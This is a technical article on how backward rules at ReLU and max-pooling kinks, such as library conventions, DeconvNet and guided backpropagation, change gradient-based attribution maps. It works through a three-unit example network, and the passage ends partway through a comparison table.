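# How gradient substitutions at ReLU, max-pooling and other nonsmooth operations change attribution maps

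## How attribution maps are computed, and where the derivative is missing

An attribution map scores how much each input to a neural network mattered to one chosen output. In an image classifier, the inputs are pixels and the output is usually the score of a single class, so the map has the shape of the image and people view it as a heatmap. Developers use attribution maps to look for faults, such as a classifier that relies on the background of a photograph. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes proposals to derive from such scores the reasons that US creditors must give consumers after refusing them a loan.

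Many methods compute the map by passing a signal backward through the network, from the chosen output to the input, with each layer transforming the signal by some rule. When every layer applies its ordinary derivative, the result is the gradient, the list of rates at which the output changes as each input changes. Other methods keep the forward computation but replace the derivative with a different rule at certain operations. This changes the map but not the model's predictions. The map may still be the derivative of the model, or it may be the derivative of another function that one can write down, or of no function at all. Which of these is true determines what a reader can conclude from the map.

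### The plain saliency map

In a linear model with class score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, the weight wᵢ is the amount by which the score rises when xᵢ rises by one, so attribution needs no backward pass. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) extended this idea to deep networks. They replaced the class score near a given image with its first-order Taylor approximation, a linear function whose weights are the partial derivatives of the score at that image. They then took the absolute value of each derivative and, for colour images, kept the largest channel value at each pixel. In the resulting plain saliency map, a high value marks a pixel where a small change moves the score a lot.

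Simonyan and colleagues also used the maps to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest. Their classifier was trained only on image labels, and the boxes had a top-5 error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winning entry, which was not restricted to image labels. Large derivatives therefore tend to fall on the object. But a localisation score is weak evidence of how well a map explains a prediction, because a network can also rely on context. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a butterfly on a leaf, where the leaf may also contribute to the prediction.

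### Forward and backward through the layers

A feed-forward network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, sums the products and often adds a constant, the bias. A convolution does this with the same weights at many positions. A nonlinear function is then applied to each sum. In many image networks this function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Image networks also use max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window of a layer.

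The backward pass follows from the chain rule, which says that the derivative of a composition is the product of the derivatives of its parts. A signal g going back through a weight matrix W becomes Wᵀg, where Wᵀ is the transpose of W. The derivative of a ReLU is 1 for positive z and 0 for negative z, so the unit multiplies the signal by 1 or 0, a factor called the unit's gate. In a max-pooling window, slightly increasing the largest value raises the output by the same amount, and slightly increasing any other value has no effect. The whole signal therefore returns to the position of the largest value, called the switch, which the software records on the forward pass. If a window holds (3, 7, 2, 5) and a signal of 4 comes back, its four inputs receive (0, 4, 0, 0).

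For a ReLU network with L layers of weights, the gradient of the score of class c is

∇f_c(x) = W₁ᵀ M₁ W₂ᵀ M₂ ⋯ M_{L−1} W_Lᵀ e_c

Here M_l is the diagonal matrix of layer l's gates, and e_c is a vector with 1 in the position of class c and 0 elsewhere. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) gives the same product with one more gate matrix at the output, because its network also applies a ReLU there. Max-pooling inserts further matrices of zeros and ones, with a single 1 per window at the switch.

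Multiplying out the matrices turns the product into a sum over all paths from an input to the output, where each term is the product of the weights and gates along one path. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) uses this form. The weights are fixed, so only the gates and switches differ from one image to the next.

### The three-unit network

A network with two inputs, three hidden units and two classes is small enough to work through by hand:

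h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₃ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

A = h₁ − 2h₂ + h₃, B = 2h₁ − h₂

The output weights are (1, −2, 1) for class A and (2, −1, 0) for class B, and there are no biases. At the input (2, 1), the hidden units receive 3, 1 and −1, which the ReLU turns into 3, 1 and 0, so A = 3 − 2 = 1 and B = 6 − 1 = 5.

The backward pass for class A starts from the output weights (1, −2, 1). Multiplying them by the gates (1, 1, 0) leaves (1, −2, 0). Input x₁ enters the first two units with weight 1 each, so its derivative is 1 − 2 = −1. Input x₂ enters them with weights 1 and −1, so its derivative is 1 + 2 = 3. The gradient of A is (−1, 3). For class B, the signal after the gates is (2, −1, 0), so the gradient is (2 − 1, 2 + 1) = (1, 3).

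Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of its input. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) credits the method to Shrikumar and colleagues. Sundararajan and colleagues motivate it by noting that practitioners debug linear models by inspecting the product of each coefficient and its feature value. At (2, 1), the method assigns (−2, 3) for class A and (2, 3) for class B.

These scores add up to the outputs, 1 and 5, because near the input the network equals a linear function wᵀx + b, whose weights w are the gradient. Gradient times input sums to wᵀx, and b is zero when the network has no biases. The method is therefore complete, meaning that its scores sum to the output, for every ReLU network without biases. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists it as complete only for linear models, which is too strict. In a network with biases, the scores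 sum to the output minus b.

### Linear regions

The gradient is (−1, 3) at other points besides (2, 1), because the gates and the matrix product stay the same as long as no hidden unit changes sign. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) states that in networks whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, the signs of the internal activations completely determine the gradient. The inputs that share one pattern of gates form a linear region, on which the network computes a single linear function. The three-unit network has four linear regions.

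| Region | Gates | Gradient of A | Gradient of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ > 0 and x₁ > x₂ | 1, 1, 0 | (−1, 3) | (1, 3) |
| x₁ + x₂ > 0 and x₁ < x₂ | 1, 0, 1 | (0, 2) | (2, 2) |
| x₁ + x₂ < 0 and x₁ > x₂ | 0, 1, 0 | (−2, 2) | (−1, 1) |
| x₁ + x₂ < 0 and x₁ < x₂ | 0, 0, 1 | (−1, 1) | (0, 0) |

The gradient jumps at a boundary between regions, although the output does not. The inputs (1.51, 1.49) and (1.49, 1.51) are almost the same point, and class A scores 2.96 at the first and 3.02 at the second. Between them, the gradient of that score changes from (−1, 3) to (0, 2).

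In *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, Gaines and Bi (2026) study how the regions of a fully connected network fit together. Each region is a polyhedron, and for almost all choices of weights, crossing one of its faces switches exactly one unit on or off. The three-unit network is an exception, because units 2 and 3 have opposite weights and crossing the line x₁ = x₂ switches both. Gaines and Bi prove that a region has, on average, at most twice as many neighbours as the network has inputs, regardless of the network's width or depth.

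The linear approximation at an input is guaranteed to be exact only within the distance to the nearest boundary. That distance is the smallest value, across all units, of the size of the number a unit receives (its pre-activation) divided by the length of that number's gradient. At (2, 1) it is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, measured it at 10,000 sampled points in small networks that classify handwritten digits. The average stayed roughly between 0.4/n and 1.5/n throughout training, where n is the number of hidden units. With 200 units that is 0.002 to 0.0075, a tiny step in a space of 784 pixels. The distance alone does not determine how fast the map changes, because crossing one boundary flips one gate among many and may alter the gradient only slightly.

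### A value at the kink and a new rule elsewhere

ReLU has slope 0 for z < 0 and slope 1 for z > 0, so it has a kink at z = 0, where the derivative is undefined. Max-pooling has a kink wherever inputs tie for the largest value in a window. *Sparks of Explainability* notes that gradient methods assume a continuously differentiable model, which a ReLU network strictly is not.

*Just-in-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a network of linear steps, ReLUs and maxima is continuous and piecewise linear, and that its derivative exists at almost every input. The derivative can be missing only on the boundaries between linear regions, which have zero volume. Anyone who needs a value there has to choose one, for instance from the Clarke subdifferential, which is the convex hull of the gradients in the adjacent regions. Automatic differentiation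 software also has to choose a value at these points.

In the three-unit network, (1.5, 1.5) is such a point, because units 2 and 3 both receive exactly zero. At (2, 1), the units receive 3, 1 and −1, so the derivative exists and no value has to be chosen. The derivative for class A is (−1, 3). A backward pass that returns any other vector there has changed the rule at a point where the derivative exists. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals during the backward pass, so it drops the −2 at unit 2 and returns (1, 1).

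Writers easily confuse the convention for ReLU's derivative at zero with rules that replace the derivative more broadly, since both concern the backward rule of the same operation. ReLU's lack of a derivative at zero is a reason to pick some number there, but it doesn't justify a rule that also acts at every other value of z. Networks with smooth activations show the difference. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes smooth activations as the norm in modern designs. Its test models include ViT-Base, which uses GELU, and EfficientNet, which uses SiLU, as well as the older ResNet101, which is piecewise linear. GELU and SiLU are shaped roughly like ReLU but have no kink, so they need no convention for one, yet a programmer can still replace their derivatives.

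Comparing two networks that give equal outputs on all inputs can reveal some of these replacements. The gradient depends only on the function a network computes, so the two networks have equal gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property implementation invariance. If a backward rule produces different maps for the two networks, at least one of the maps is not the derivative of their shared function.

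### Why people depart from the gradient

Plain saliency maps look grainy, with high values scattered over both the object and the background. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2019) collects three earlier explanations. The scattered pixels may matter to the network; the gradient may fluctuate meaninglessly because it jumps between regions; or important features may have small derivatives because the score has levelled off.

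Kim and colleagues tested whether a saliency map can highlight something useless. They covered the upper left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with a 10 × 10 patch of random values and trained a convolutional network on these images. Accuracy hardly changed. The saliency maps were nonzero on the patch, although it held no information about the class, and Kim and colleagues concluded that such maps can be untruthful. This conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports, because the trained network can still respond to a patch that is useless for the task, and a nonzero derivative is then correct. The experiment does show that a model can be sensitive to pixels that are irrelevant to the task, and many users of heatmaps care about relevance.

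Later work attributes much of the fine-grained noise in gradient maps to the learned function. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) trained otherwise identical networks with the corner of the ReLU smoothed by different amounts, using three image datasets and ten random seeds per dataset. On average, networks with sharper corners produced more fine-grained gradient maps. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still treats as uncertain whether the noise encodes real features of the model or comes from the limits of the method.

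One can also smooth the map after training, as SmoothGrad does by adding random noise to the input many times and averaging the gradients. Sarpong and Commey show that, with Gaussian noise, the average of the signed gradients is the exact gradient of a blurred copy of the model. This does not hold if the absolute values are taken before averaging. Mehrpanah and colleagues measure how far explanations of such smoothed models differ from those of the original network, and call the difference the explanation gap. In their account, a smoother map loses some faithfulness.

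The other common complaint is saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate it with f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the derivative is 0, so gradient times input is also 0, even though raising x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. The derivative is again correct, because a small change at x = 2 doesn't affect the output. But a user who wants to know why the output is 1 rather than 0 is asking about the larger change from x = 0 to x = 2, which the derivative at one point doesn't measure.

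### Faithfulness

Shanklin and colleagues define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. A faithful map has to agree with what the model computes at that input and with what happens when the input changes. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) focuses on the computation, comparing the hidden activations for an altered image with those for the original, because the model can reach the same prediction through different internal computations. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) bases its definition on changes to the input. The scores must predict the effects of a stated family of interventions within a stated tolerance, and the model's training must have included inputs altered in that way.

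A map can meet one requirement without meeting the other. For class A at (2, 1), gradient times input assigns −2 to x₁ and 3 to x₂. Setting x₂ to zero lowers the score from 1 to −2, a fall of 3, which matches its attribution. Setting x₁ to zero raises the score from 1 to 2, so the effect of x₁ is −1, but its attribution of −2 is twice that. The mismatch arises because the move from (2, 1) to (0, 1) crosses the line x₁ = x₂, where two gates flip. Agreement is exact for any change that stays within the region.

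Infidelity, one of the measures that Shanklin and colleagues compare, is the average squared difference between the change in score predicted from the attributions and the actual change. For the gradient of class A, it is 0 for changes inside the region and 1 for removing x₁. Two other measures record the drop in the score after deleting the highlighted features or after keeping only those features. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these three measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, so a claim of faithfulness means little unless its author specifies which changes to the input it covers.

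Sixt and colleagues apply two quicker checks, which test only whether a map depends on the model and the class. The randomisation test, which they take from Adebayo and colleagues (2018), replaces learned weights with random ones and checks that the map changes. The random-logit check computes the map for a different, randomly chosen class and checks that it changes. In the three-unit network, gradient times input changes from (−2, 3) for class A to (2, 3) for class B. The plain saliency map is (1, 3) for both, because the two gradients differ only in a sign, which the absolute value removes.

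## The value software assigns at a kink

At the input (1.5, 1.5), units 2 and 3 of the three-unit network both receive exactly zero, and the backward pass requires a value for each of their gates. PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX all use 0. Only unit 1 then contributes to the gradient, and the backward pass for class A returns (1, 1). This is neither the gradient on one side of the kink, (−1, 3), nor the gradient on the other, (0, 2), nor an average of the two.

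### The Clarke subdifferential

A function is locally Lipschitz if, near every point, it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved. Such a function has a gradient at almost every point. The Clarke subdifferential uses those gradients to describe the remaining points:

∂ᶜf(x) = conv { lim ∇f(yₖ) : yₖ → x, with f differentiable at every yₖ }

The set at x consists of every limit of gradients taken at differentiable points approaching x, together with all weighted averages of those limits (the convex hull, written conv). Inside a linear region, the set contains only the gradient.

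Near zero, ReLU has slopes 0 and 1, so its Clarke subdifferential at zero is the interval [0, 1]. When entries in a max-pooling window tie for the maximum, a tiny change can make any one of them the largest, and the gradient then has a 1 at that entry and zeros elsewhere. The Clarke subdifferential at the tie is the set of all weighted averages of these gradients. For the window (7, 3, 7, 2), it is the set of vectors (a, 0, 1 − a, 0) with 0 ≤ a ≤ 1.

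*On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff* (Boustany, 2024) describes two ways to choose from this set. The libraries send the whole signal to the first tied position, which gives (1, 0, 0, 0). The alternative is to divide the signal equally between the tied positions, which gives (½, 0, ½, 0), the shortest vector in the set.

For class A at (1.5, 1.5), the Clarke subdifferential is the line segment from (−1, 3) to (0, 2). The library returns (1, 1), which lies outside this segment, even though the derivative of 0 it uses at each gate belongs to the Clarke subdifferential of ReLU.

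### Where the chain rule fails

For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x for every x, so its derivative is 1 everywhere, including at 0. But at x = 0, backpropagation with ReLU′(0) = 0 gives 0 for each term, so it returns 0. More generally, setting ReLU′(0) = s gives 2s, which is correct only when s = ½.

Setting s = ½ everywhere can still give a wrong derivative. ReLU(ReLU(x)) is the same function as ReLU(x), but its derivative at zero is computed as ½ × ½ = ¼. Writing x as ReLU(ReLU(x)) − ReLU(−x) then gives a derivative of ¼ + ½ = ¾ at zero instead of 1.

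The Clarke subdifferential of a sum lies inside the sum of the separate subdifferentials but can be smaller. Here the separate sets add up to [0, 2], while the correct set contains only 1. Software picks one element for each operation independently, so the choices can be inconsistent. On either side of x = 0, exactly one of the two ReLUs is active, so their gates are (1, 0) or (0, 1). The convention uses (0, 0), which occurs at no nearby point. Likewise, none of the four linear regions of the three-unit network has the gates (1, 0, 0) that the software uses at (1.5, 1.5).

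Bertoin, Bolte and colleagues (2021), in *Numerical influence of ReLU’(0) on backpropagation*, show that a programmer can obtain any value at the kink by rewriting the function. They replace ReLU(x) with

ReLU(x) + s(ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x) + x)

The bracket is always zero, so the function has not changed. But at x = 0 the libraries compute the derivative of the bracket as 0 − 0 + 1 = 1, so they give the whole expression the derivative s. The output of backpropagation at a kink therefore depends on how the program is written, and implementation invariance fails there.

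Yurii Nesterov's lexicographic derivative avoids such mismatches by fixing a list of directions in advance. It moves away from the point in the first direction and uses the later ones to settle whatever remains undecided. Every operation uses the same list, so the gates are consistent. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) and the direction +1, the first ReLU switches on, the second stays off, and the result is 1. In the three-unit network at (1.5, 1.5), increasing x₁ before x₂ turns unit 2 on and leaves unit 3 off, which gives (−1, 3), the gradient of the region on that side. Increasing x₂ first gives (0, 2) instead. The result still depends on the conventional choice of directions, but it always lies in the Clarke subdifferential.

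### Conservative fields

Ordinary backpropagation can leave the Clarke subdifferential, so describing its output takes a larger class of objects. Bolte and Pauwels (2019), in *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning*, start from the idea that integrating a derivative should recover the change in the function. They consider a map D that assigns a set of vectors to each point. (The sets must be nonempty and compact, and D must have a closed graph, so that limits of its vectors at nearby points also belong to it.) D is a conservative field for f if, along every absolutely continuous curve x(t),

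d/dt f(x(t)) = ⟨v, x′(t)⟩ for every v in D(x(t)), at almost every time t

The angle brackets denote the dot product. Equivalently, the integral of D around any closed loop is zero, whichever vectors one picks from the sets along the way.

This definition allows ReLU′(0) to be any number s, even one far outside [0, 1], such as 17. A curve on the number line may cross zero at isolated times, which don't affect an integral. If it spends longer at zero, its velocity is zero at almost all of those times, so s times the velocity is zero too.

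Conservative fields also obey the chain rule. Suppose J₁ is conservative for an inner function F₁ and J₂ for an outer function F₂. The inner function maps a curve of inputs to a curve of intermediate values, along which J₂ gives the correct rate of change. J₁ and J₂ may each fail at a set of times with total length zero, but the union of these sets also has total length zero, so the matrix product J₂J₁ is conservative for the composition. A backward pass multiplies such matrices layer by layer, so its output belongs to a conservative field of the network. Bolte and Pauwels prove this for a broad class of programs that includes ReLU networks.

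Their first theorem is that a conservative field for f equals the gradient of f at almost every point. The proof considers all the lines parallel to a given direction. Integrating the field along each line gives the change in f, so the field's component in that direction equals the directional derivative at almost every point of the line. Since this holds on every parallel line, it holds at almost every point of the space. Repeating the argument for each coordinate direction gives all the partial derivatives.

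Where f has a kink, the value of a conservative field is only partly constrained. In the three-unit network, the line x₁ = x₂ is a kink, and a curve can run along it. For positive t, the score of class A at (t, t) is 2t, so the components of any vector that a conservative field contains there must sum to 2. Backpropagation with ReLU′(0) = s returns (1 − 3s, 1 + 3s), which meets this requirement for every s but lies in the Clarke subdifferential only for s between ⅓ and ⅔. Bolte and Pauwels prove a general version, the projection formula, for a large class of functions and fields. It says that the space can be divided into smooth pieces, such as regions, faces and edges, so that the field's component along each piece equals the gradient of f restricted to that piece, and only the perpendicular component is free.

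Traoré (2026), in *Piecewise smooth functions and conservative fields*, proves a related result for any continuous function made of finitely many smooth pieces. If a program returns the gradient of whichever piece it uses at each point, those gradients always form a selection from a conservative field. In one example, Traoré writes |x| as −x for negative x, x for positive x and 2x at the single point 0. The function is still |x|, but the program returns a gradient of 2 at 0, which is outside the Clarke subdifferential [−1, 1]. The theorem allows pieces with boundaries too irregular for Bolte and Pauwels' geometric argument, but their earlier result already covered ReLU networks, whose pieces have flat boundaries.

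### Rounding and ties

In exact arithmetic, if weights are chosen at random, the probability that the value at a kink matters is zero. But computers round, so a small nonzero sum can come out as exactly zero. Bertoin and colleagues trained two copies of a fully connected network on the MNIST handwritten digits, with the same starting weights and the same sequence of training batches. One copy used ReLU′(0) = 0 and the other used 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, the two copies had identical weights until iteration 65, when a unit received exactly zero and the weights began to differ. A repeat of the run with 0 matched the original exactly, so the difference did not come from other randomness. In 64-bit arithmetic, the difference disappeared.

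They then drew 1,000 random sets of weights for a network with three hidden layers of 256 units and ran the whole dataset through each. In 32-bit arithmetic, 40% of the draws produced a different result for at least one mini-batch, but only about one in 500,000 combinations of weights and mini-batch was affected. In the median affected case, the difference was 25 times as long as the original gradient.

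Boustany studied max-pooling in a similar way, beginning with two programs for the maximum of four numbers. At a tie, the first program sends the gradient to the first tied entry and the second divides it equally among the tied entries. Boustany applied both to t × (1, 2, 3, 4) and subtracted the second program's derivative with respect to t from the first's. The programs always return the same maximum, so the difference should be zero. At t = 0, however, all four entries tie. The first program gives a derivative of 1 and the second gives the average, 2.5, so the difference is −1.5. Each derivative is defensible on its own, because the maximum is t for negative t and 4t for positive t, and its Clarke subdifferential at zero, [1, 4], contains both values.

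With the vector (1.4, 1.4, 1.4, 1.4), the entries tie at every t, but both programs should return 1.4. In 32-bit arithmetic their answers differed by about 6 × 10⁻⁸, because averaging introduces a rounding error. Boustany calls this a compensation error, as opposed to a bifurcation, where the answers differ even in exact arithmetic. In a 32-bit MNIST test of LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, 98.78% of the weight draws showed only differences near machine precision. The other 1.22% showed much larger differences, with a peak around 10⁻³.

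Boustany repeated the sampling on VGG11, a larger convolutional network, with the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

| Precision | ReLU′(0), weight draws affected | ReLU′(0), mini-batches affected | Max-pooling, weight draws affected | Max-pooling, mini-batches affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 100% | 0.05% | 100% | 100% |
| 32 bits | 40% | 0.0002% | 100% | 46.67% |
| 64 bits | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

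The ReLU columns come from Bertoin and colleagues and the max-pooling columns from Boustany. The two studies used different networks and datasets, and Boustany counted only differences above a threshold meant to exclude rounding errors, so the ReLU and max-pooling results are not directly comparable. But the effect vanished at 64-bit precision in both studies.

The consequences for training seem smaller than Bertoin and colleagues first reported. In their original experiments, changing ReLU′(0) from 0 to 1 lowered ResNet50's ImageNet accuracy from about 75% to 63% in one run and 55% in another. According to Boustany, a 2023 erratum describes the effect on learning as considerably less pronounced. Boustany also trained networks with a max-pooling rule that takes (1 − β) times the first-entry vector plus β times the equal split. In a four-way tie with β = 100, the first entry receives −74 times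 the signal and each of the others receives 25 times the signal. These factors sum to 1, so the rule remains conservative. VGG11 trained normally with this value of β, even at 16 bits, and became unstable only with much larger values.

Both studies vary the network's weights and differentiate the training loss with respect to them. Neither measures attribution maps, which are computed by fixing the weights and differentiating a class score with respect to the input. The theorems still apply to these maps because the class score, as a function of the input, is built from the same operations. But the percentages describe random weights and whole batches, so they do not carry over to a user who has one trained network and often one image.

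### Inputs that land on a kink

Almost no input lies exactly at a kink, but the inputs people choose are not random. Boustany notes that images often contain areas of uniform colour, especially near edges and on flat surfaces. A convolution applies the same weights at every position, so its outputs are equal throughout such an area, and a max-pooling window inside it has a tie. The library then sends the whole signal to the first position, usually the top left of the window, which shifts the map slightly in that direction. An equal split would spread the signal out. If all the pixels that feed the tied units lie inside the uniform area, the two conventions distribute the derivatives differently among those pixels but give the same total over the area.

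Zero padding can create uniform areas too, such as when someone adds a black border to make an image fit the network's input size. Convolution layers also add zeros around their inputs, but a unit at the edge still receives real pixels and usually a bias, so the padding alone does not put it at a kink. If those pixels and the bias are also zero, the unit's total input is exactly zero. Padding can also break ties in a uniform area that is not black, because only the units at the edge of the image receive padded zeros.

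Some ties persist over whole regions of input space. Many networks apply max-pooling after ReLU, and if all the units in a window are inactive, the window contains only zeros and stays tied under small changes to the image. The ordinary gradient is unaffected because the ReLU derivative is zero at every tied position, so no signal passes whichever position max-pooling selects. A backward rule that ignores which ReLUs were inactive in the forward pass lets the signal through. The library's arbitrary choice of the first position then affects the map at many inputs, not only on a set of zero volume.

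In a network without biases, an all-zero image gives every unit an input of exactly zero. Backpropagation with ReLU′(0) = 0 then returns a zero gradient for every input and every class. In the three-unit network, the Clarke subdifferential of class A at (0, 0) is the convex hull of the four regional gradients (−1, 3), (0, 2), (−2, 2) and (−1, 1). Every vector in this set has a second component of at least 1, so the set does not contain the zero vector. A user who read the zero map literally would wrongly conclude that no small change to the image affects the score.

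People evaluate gradients at all-zero images because these often serve as a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of information. Sundararajan and colleagues' integrated gradients method averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline to the input, then multiplies the average by the input minus the baseline. From (0, 0) to (2, 1), the gradient of class A is (−1, 3) everywhere except at the start, so the exact attributions are (−2, 3). A program that averages 50 evenly spaced points, including the start but not the end, returns (−1.96, 2.94). The error shrinks with more points.

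Adding more points along the path does not help when the whole path lies on a kink. The line from (0, 0) to (1.5, 1.5) runs along x₁ = x₂, and the score of class A rises from 0 to 3. With ReLU′(0) = 0, backpropagation returns (1, 1) at every point after the start, and the attributions are (1.5, 1.5). With ReLU′(0) = 1, it returns (−2, 4), and the attributions are (−3, 6). Both pairs sum to 3, as the theory of conservative fields guarantees, but x₁'s contribution is positive in one and negative in the other. The same can happen with a uniform patch and a black baseline, because the patch stays uniform along the path. In such cases, an attribution map should come with the convention used for ties, or the user should compare maps computed under two conventions.

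### A test for backward rules

Suppose a rule replaces the derivative away from kinks, and let V(x) be the vector it returns at input x, before any multiplication by the input. By Bolte and Pauwels' theorem, if V came from a conservative field of the model, it would equal the model's gradient at almost every input. So if V differs from the gradient on a region of positive volume, it is not a derivative of the model, even in the weak sense that covers backpropagation at kinks.

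Such a rule may still be the gradient of another function g. Suppose V has a constant value vᵢ on each of finitely many polyhedral regions that together fill the input space. Many rules that depend on the input only through its gates and switches have this form. If g is continuous and has gradient V inside each region, then on region i it must be a linear function plus a constant:

g(x) = vᵢ·x + cᵢ

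Where regions i and j share a face, the two formulas must agree at every point of the face. Writing this down for two points p and q on the face and subtracting gives

(vᵢ − vⱼ)·(p − q) = 0

The difference p − q can point in any direction along the face, so the jump vᵢ − vⱼ must be perpendicular to the boundary. The projection formula gives the same condition because it fixes the component of a conservative field along a boundary.

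The condition is also sufficient if it holds at every boundary. Around any point p, one can set g(x) = vᵢ·(x − p) in each region that touches p. Neighbouring formulas agree on their shared face because the jump is perpendicular to it. These local functions differ only by constants where they overlap, and they join into a single continuous function g because the input space has no holes. Traoré's theorem then implies that V is a selection from a conservative field of g, provided V takes the value of one of the adjacent regions at each boundary point.

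The function g must be continuous. Otherwise every piecewise constant rule would pass, because g could equal vᵢ·x on each region. But g would then jump at boundaries where these pieces don't match, and integrating V along a path across such a boundary would not recover the change in g.

In the three-unit network, the boundary x₁ = x₂ runs in the direction (1, 1), so a jump perpendicular to the boundary has zero dot product with (1, 1). The table shows this for class A where x₁ + x₂ > 0.

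| Backward rule | Value for x₁ > x₂ | Value for x₁ < x₂ | Jump | Jump · (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | (−1, 3) | (0, 2) | (−1, 1) | 0 |
| Gate of unit 2 always 1 | (−1, 3) | (−2, 4) | (1, −1) | 0 |
| Absolute value of the gradient | (1, 3) | (0, 2) | (1, 1) | 2 |

The rule that always sets the gate of unit 2 to 1 differs from the gradient wherever x₁ < x₂, so it is not the derivative of class A. It also passes at the other boundary. It is the gradient of h₁ − 2(x₁ − x₂) + h₃, the score the network would compute if unit 2 had no ReLU.

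The absolute value of the gradient, which the plain saliency map uses, is not itself the gradient of a continuous function. Integrating it from (1, 1) to (2, 2) just on the side where x₁ > x₂ gives a rise of 1 + 3 = 4. Returning just on the other side gives a fall of 0 + 2 = 2. This leaves a net change of 2 around the loop, whereas a continuous function would have a net change of zero. The plain saliency map still shows how strongly the score responds to each pixel.

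A continuous g exists only if the condition holds at every boundary, so a single failure rules g out. Some rules also use the sizes of the activations, so their output varies within a region. Where that variation is smooth, V must also satisfy a second condition, ∂Vᵢ/∂xⱼ = ∂Vⱼ/∂xᵢ for all i and j.

To test whether a rule's attribution maps are gradients of a single function, we compare the maps it produces at neighbouring inputs. One map alone is not enough, because any vector v is the gradient of the linear function v·x.

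## DeconvNet and guided backpropagation, which discard negative signals

DeconvNet and guided backpropagation replace the ReLU derivative with rules that discard negative signals during the backward pass. Their maps show clean outlines where the plain saliency map shows scattered dots, and guided backpropagation is still in use. *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025) applies it to heart recordings to measure how relevant each part of a recording is to the classifier's output. The paper writes the map as a partial derivative of the class score, but the map differs from that derivative wherever discarding a negative signal changes the result.

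### Four conditions at the same ReLU

Suppose a ReLU unit receives z on the forward pass and outputs a = max(0, z). On the backward pass a signal R arrives at its output, and the unit passes on either R or 0.

| Rule | The unit passes on R when |
|---|---|
| Gradient | z > 0 |
| DeconvNet | R > 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | z > 0 and R > 0 |
| RectGrad | a × R > τ |

DeconvNet began as a way to see which pattern in an image activates a given unit. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, kept one activation in a layer, set the others to zero and ran the layers in reverse. At each step they undid the pooling, applied a ReLU to the signal and convolved it with the transposed filters. They applied the ReLU because the network's feature maps are never negative, so a valid reconstruction should not be negative either. Simonyan and colleagues then showed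 that this procedure is the same as backpropagation except at the ReLU step. The reason for applying the ReLU does not hold for derivatives, which can be negative because the output can fall as an activation rises, even though the activation itself is never negative.

DeconvNet proved useful for inspecting features. Zeiler and Fergus used it to find faults in the leading image classifier of the time, including artefacts from the large steps between filter positions in the first layer. They made the filters smaller and the steps shorter, and accuracy improved. They also covered parts of test images with a grey square. When the square hid the structure that DeconvNet had shown for a feature map, activity in that map dropped sharply.

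Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced guided backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity* for a network without max-pooling, where DeconvNet failed to produce recognisable images of what the higher layers detect. They combined DeconvNet's condition with the gradient's to block signals from neurons that lower the activation being visualised. They judged the resulting images by eye and found them much sharper. They stated that neither method computes a true gradient, only "an imputed version".

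*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) notes that other researchers reinvented guided backpropagation under the name DeSaliNet. It tests two variants of the method, one that changes the gradient at every ReLU and one that changes it only at ReLUs in the convolutional layers. Anyone reporting guided backpropagation results therefore needs to specify which ReLUs they changed.

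RectGrad, which Kim and colleagues proposed to reduce noise in saliency maps, removes small positive contributions as well as negative ones. It estimates a unit's contribution to the score as a × R, the unit's activation times the signal propagated back to it, and passes the signal on only if this product exceeds a threshold τ. The threshold is a chosen percentile of these products in each layer. At the end, RectGrad multiplies the signal by the input and sets negative results to zero. With τ = 0, it equals guided backpropagation followed by these two steps.

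Kim and colleagues defend removing negative contributions with the example score a₁ + 10a₂ − 100a₃ + 1000a₄ at the activations (3, 2, 1, 0). The four contributions are 3, 20, −100 and 0. If only one unit may pass its signal on, RectGrad selects the second. They argue that the important units are those that raise the score, because a classifier chooses the class with the highest score. But the score is −77 and would be 23 without the third unit, so a map that leaves this unit out cannot show why the score is low.

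### The three-unit network

At (2, 1), the hidden units of the three-unit network receive 3, 1 and −1. The output weights are (1, −2, 1) for class A and (2, −1, 0) for class B.

| Rule | Signal after the ReLUs, class A | Map, class A | Signal after the ReLUs, class B | Map, class B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, −2, 0) | (−1, 3) | (2, −1, 0) | (1, 3) |
| DeconvNet | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 2) | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 2) |
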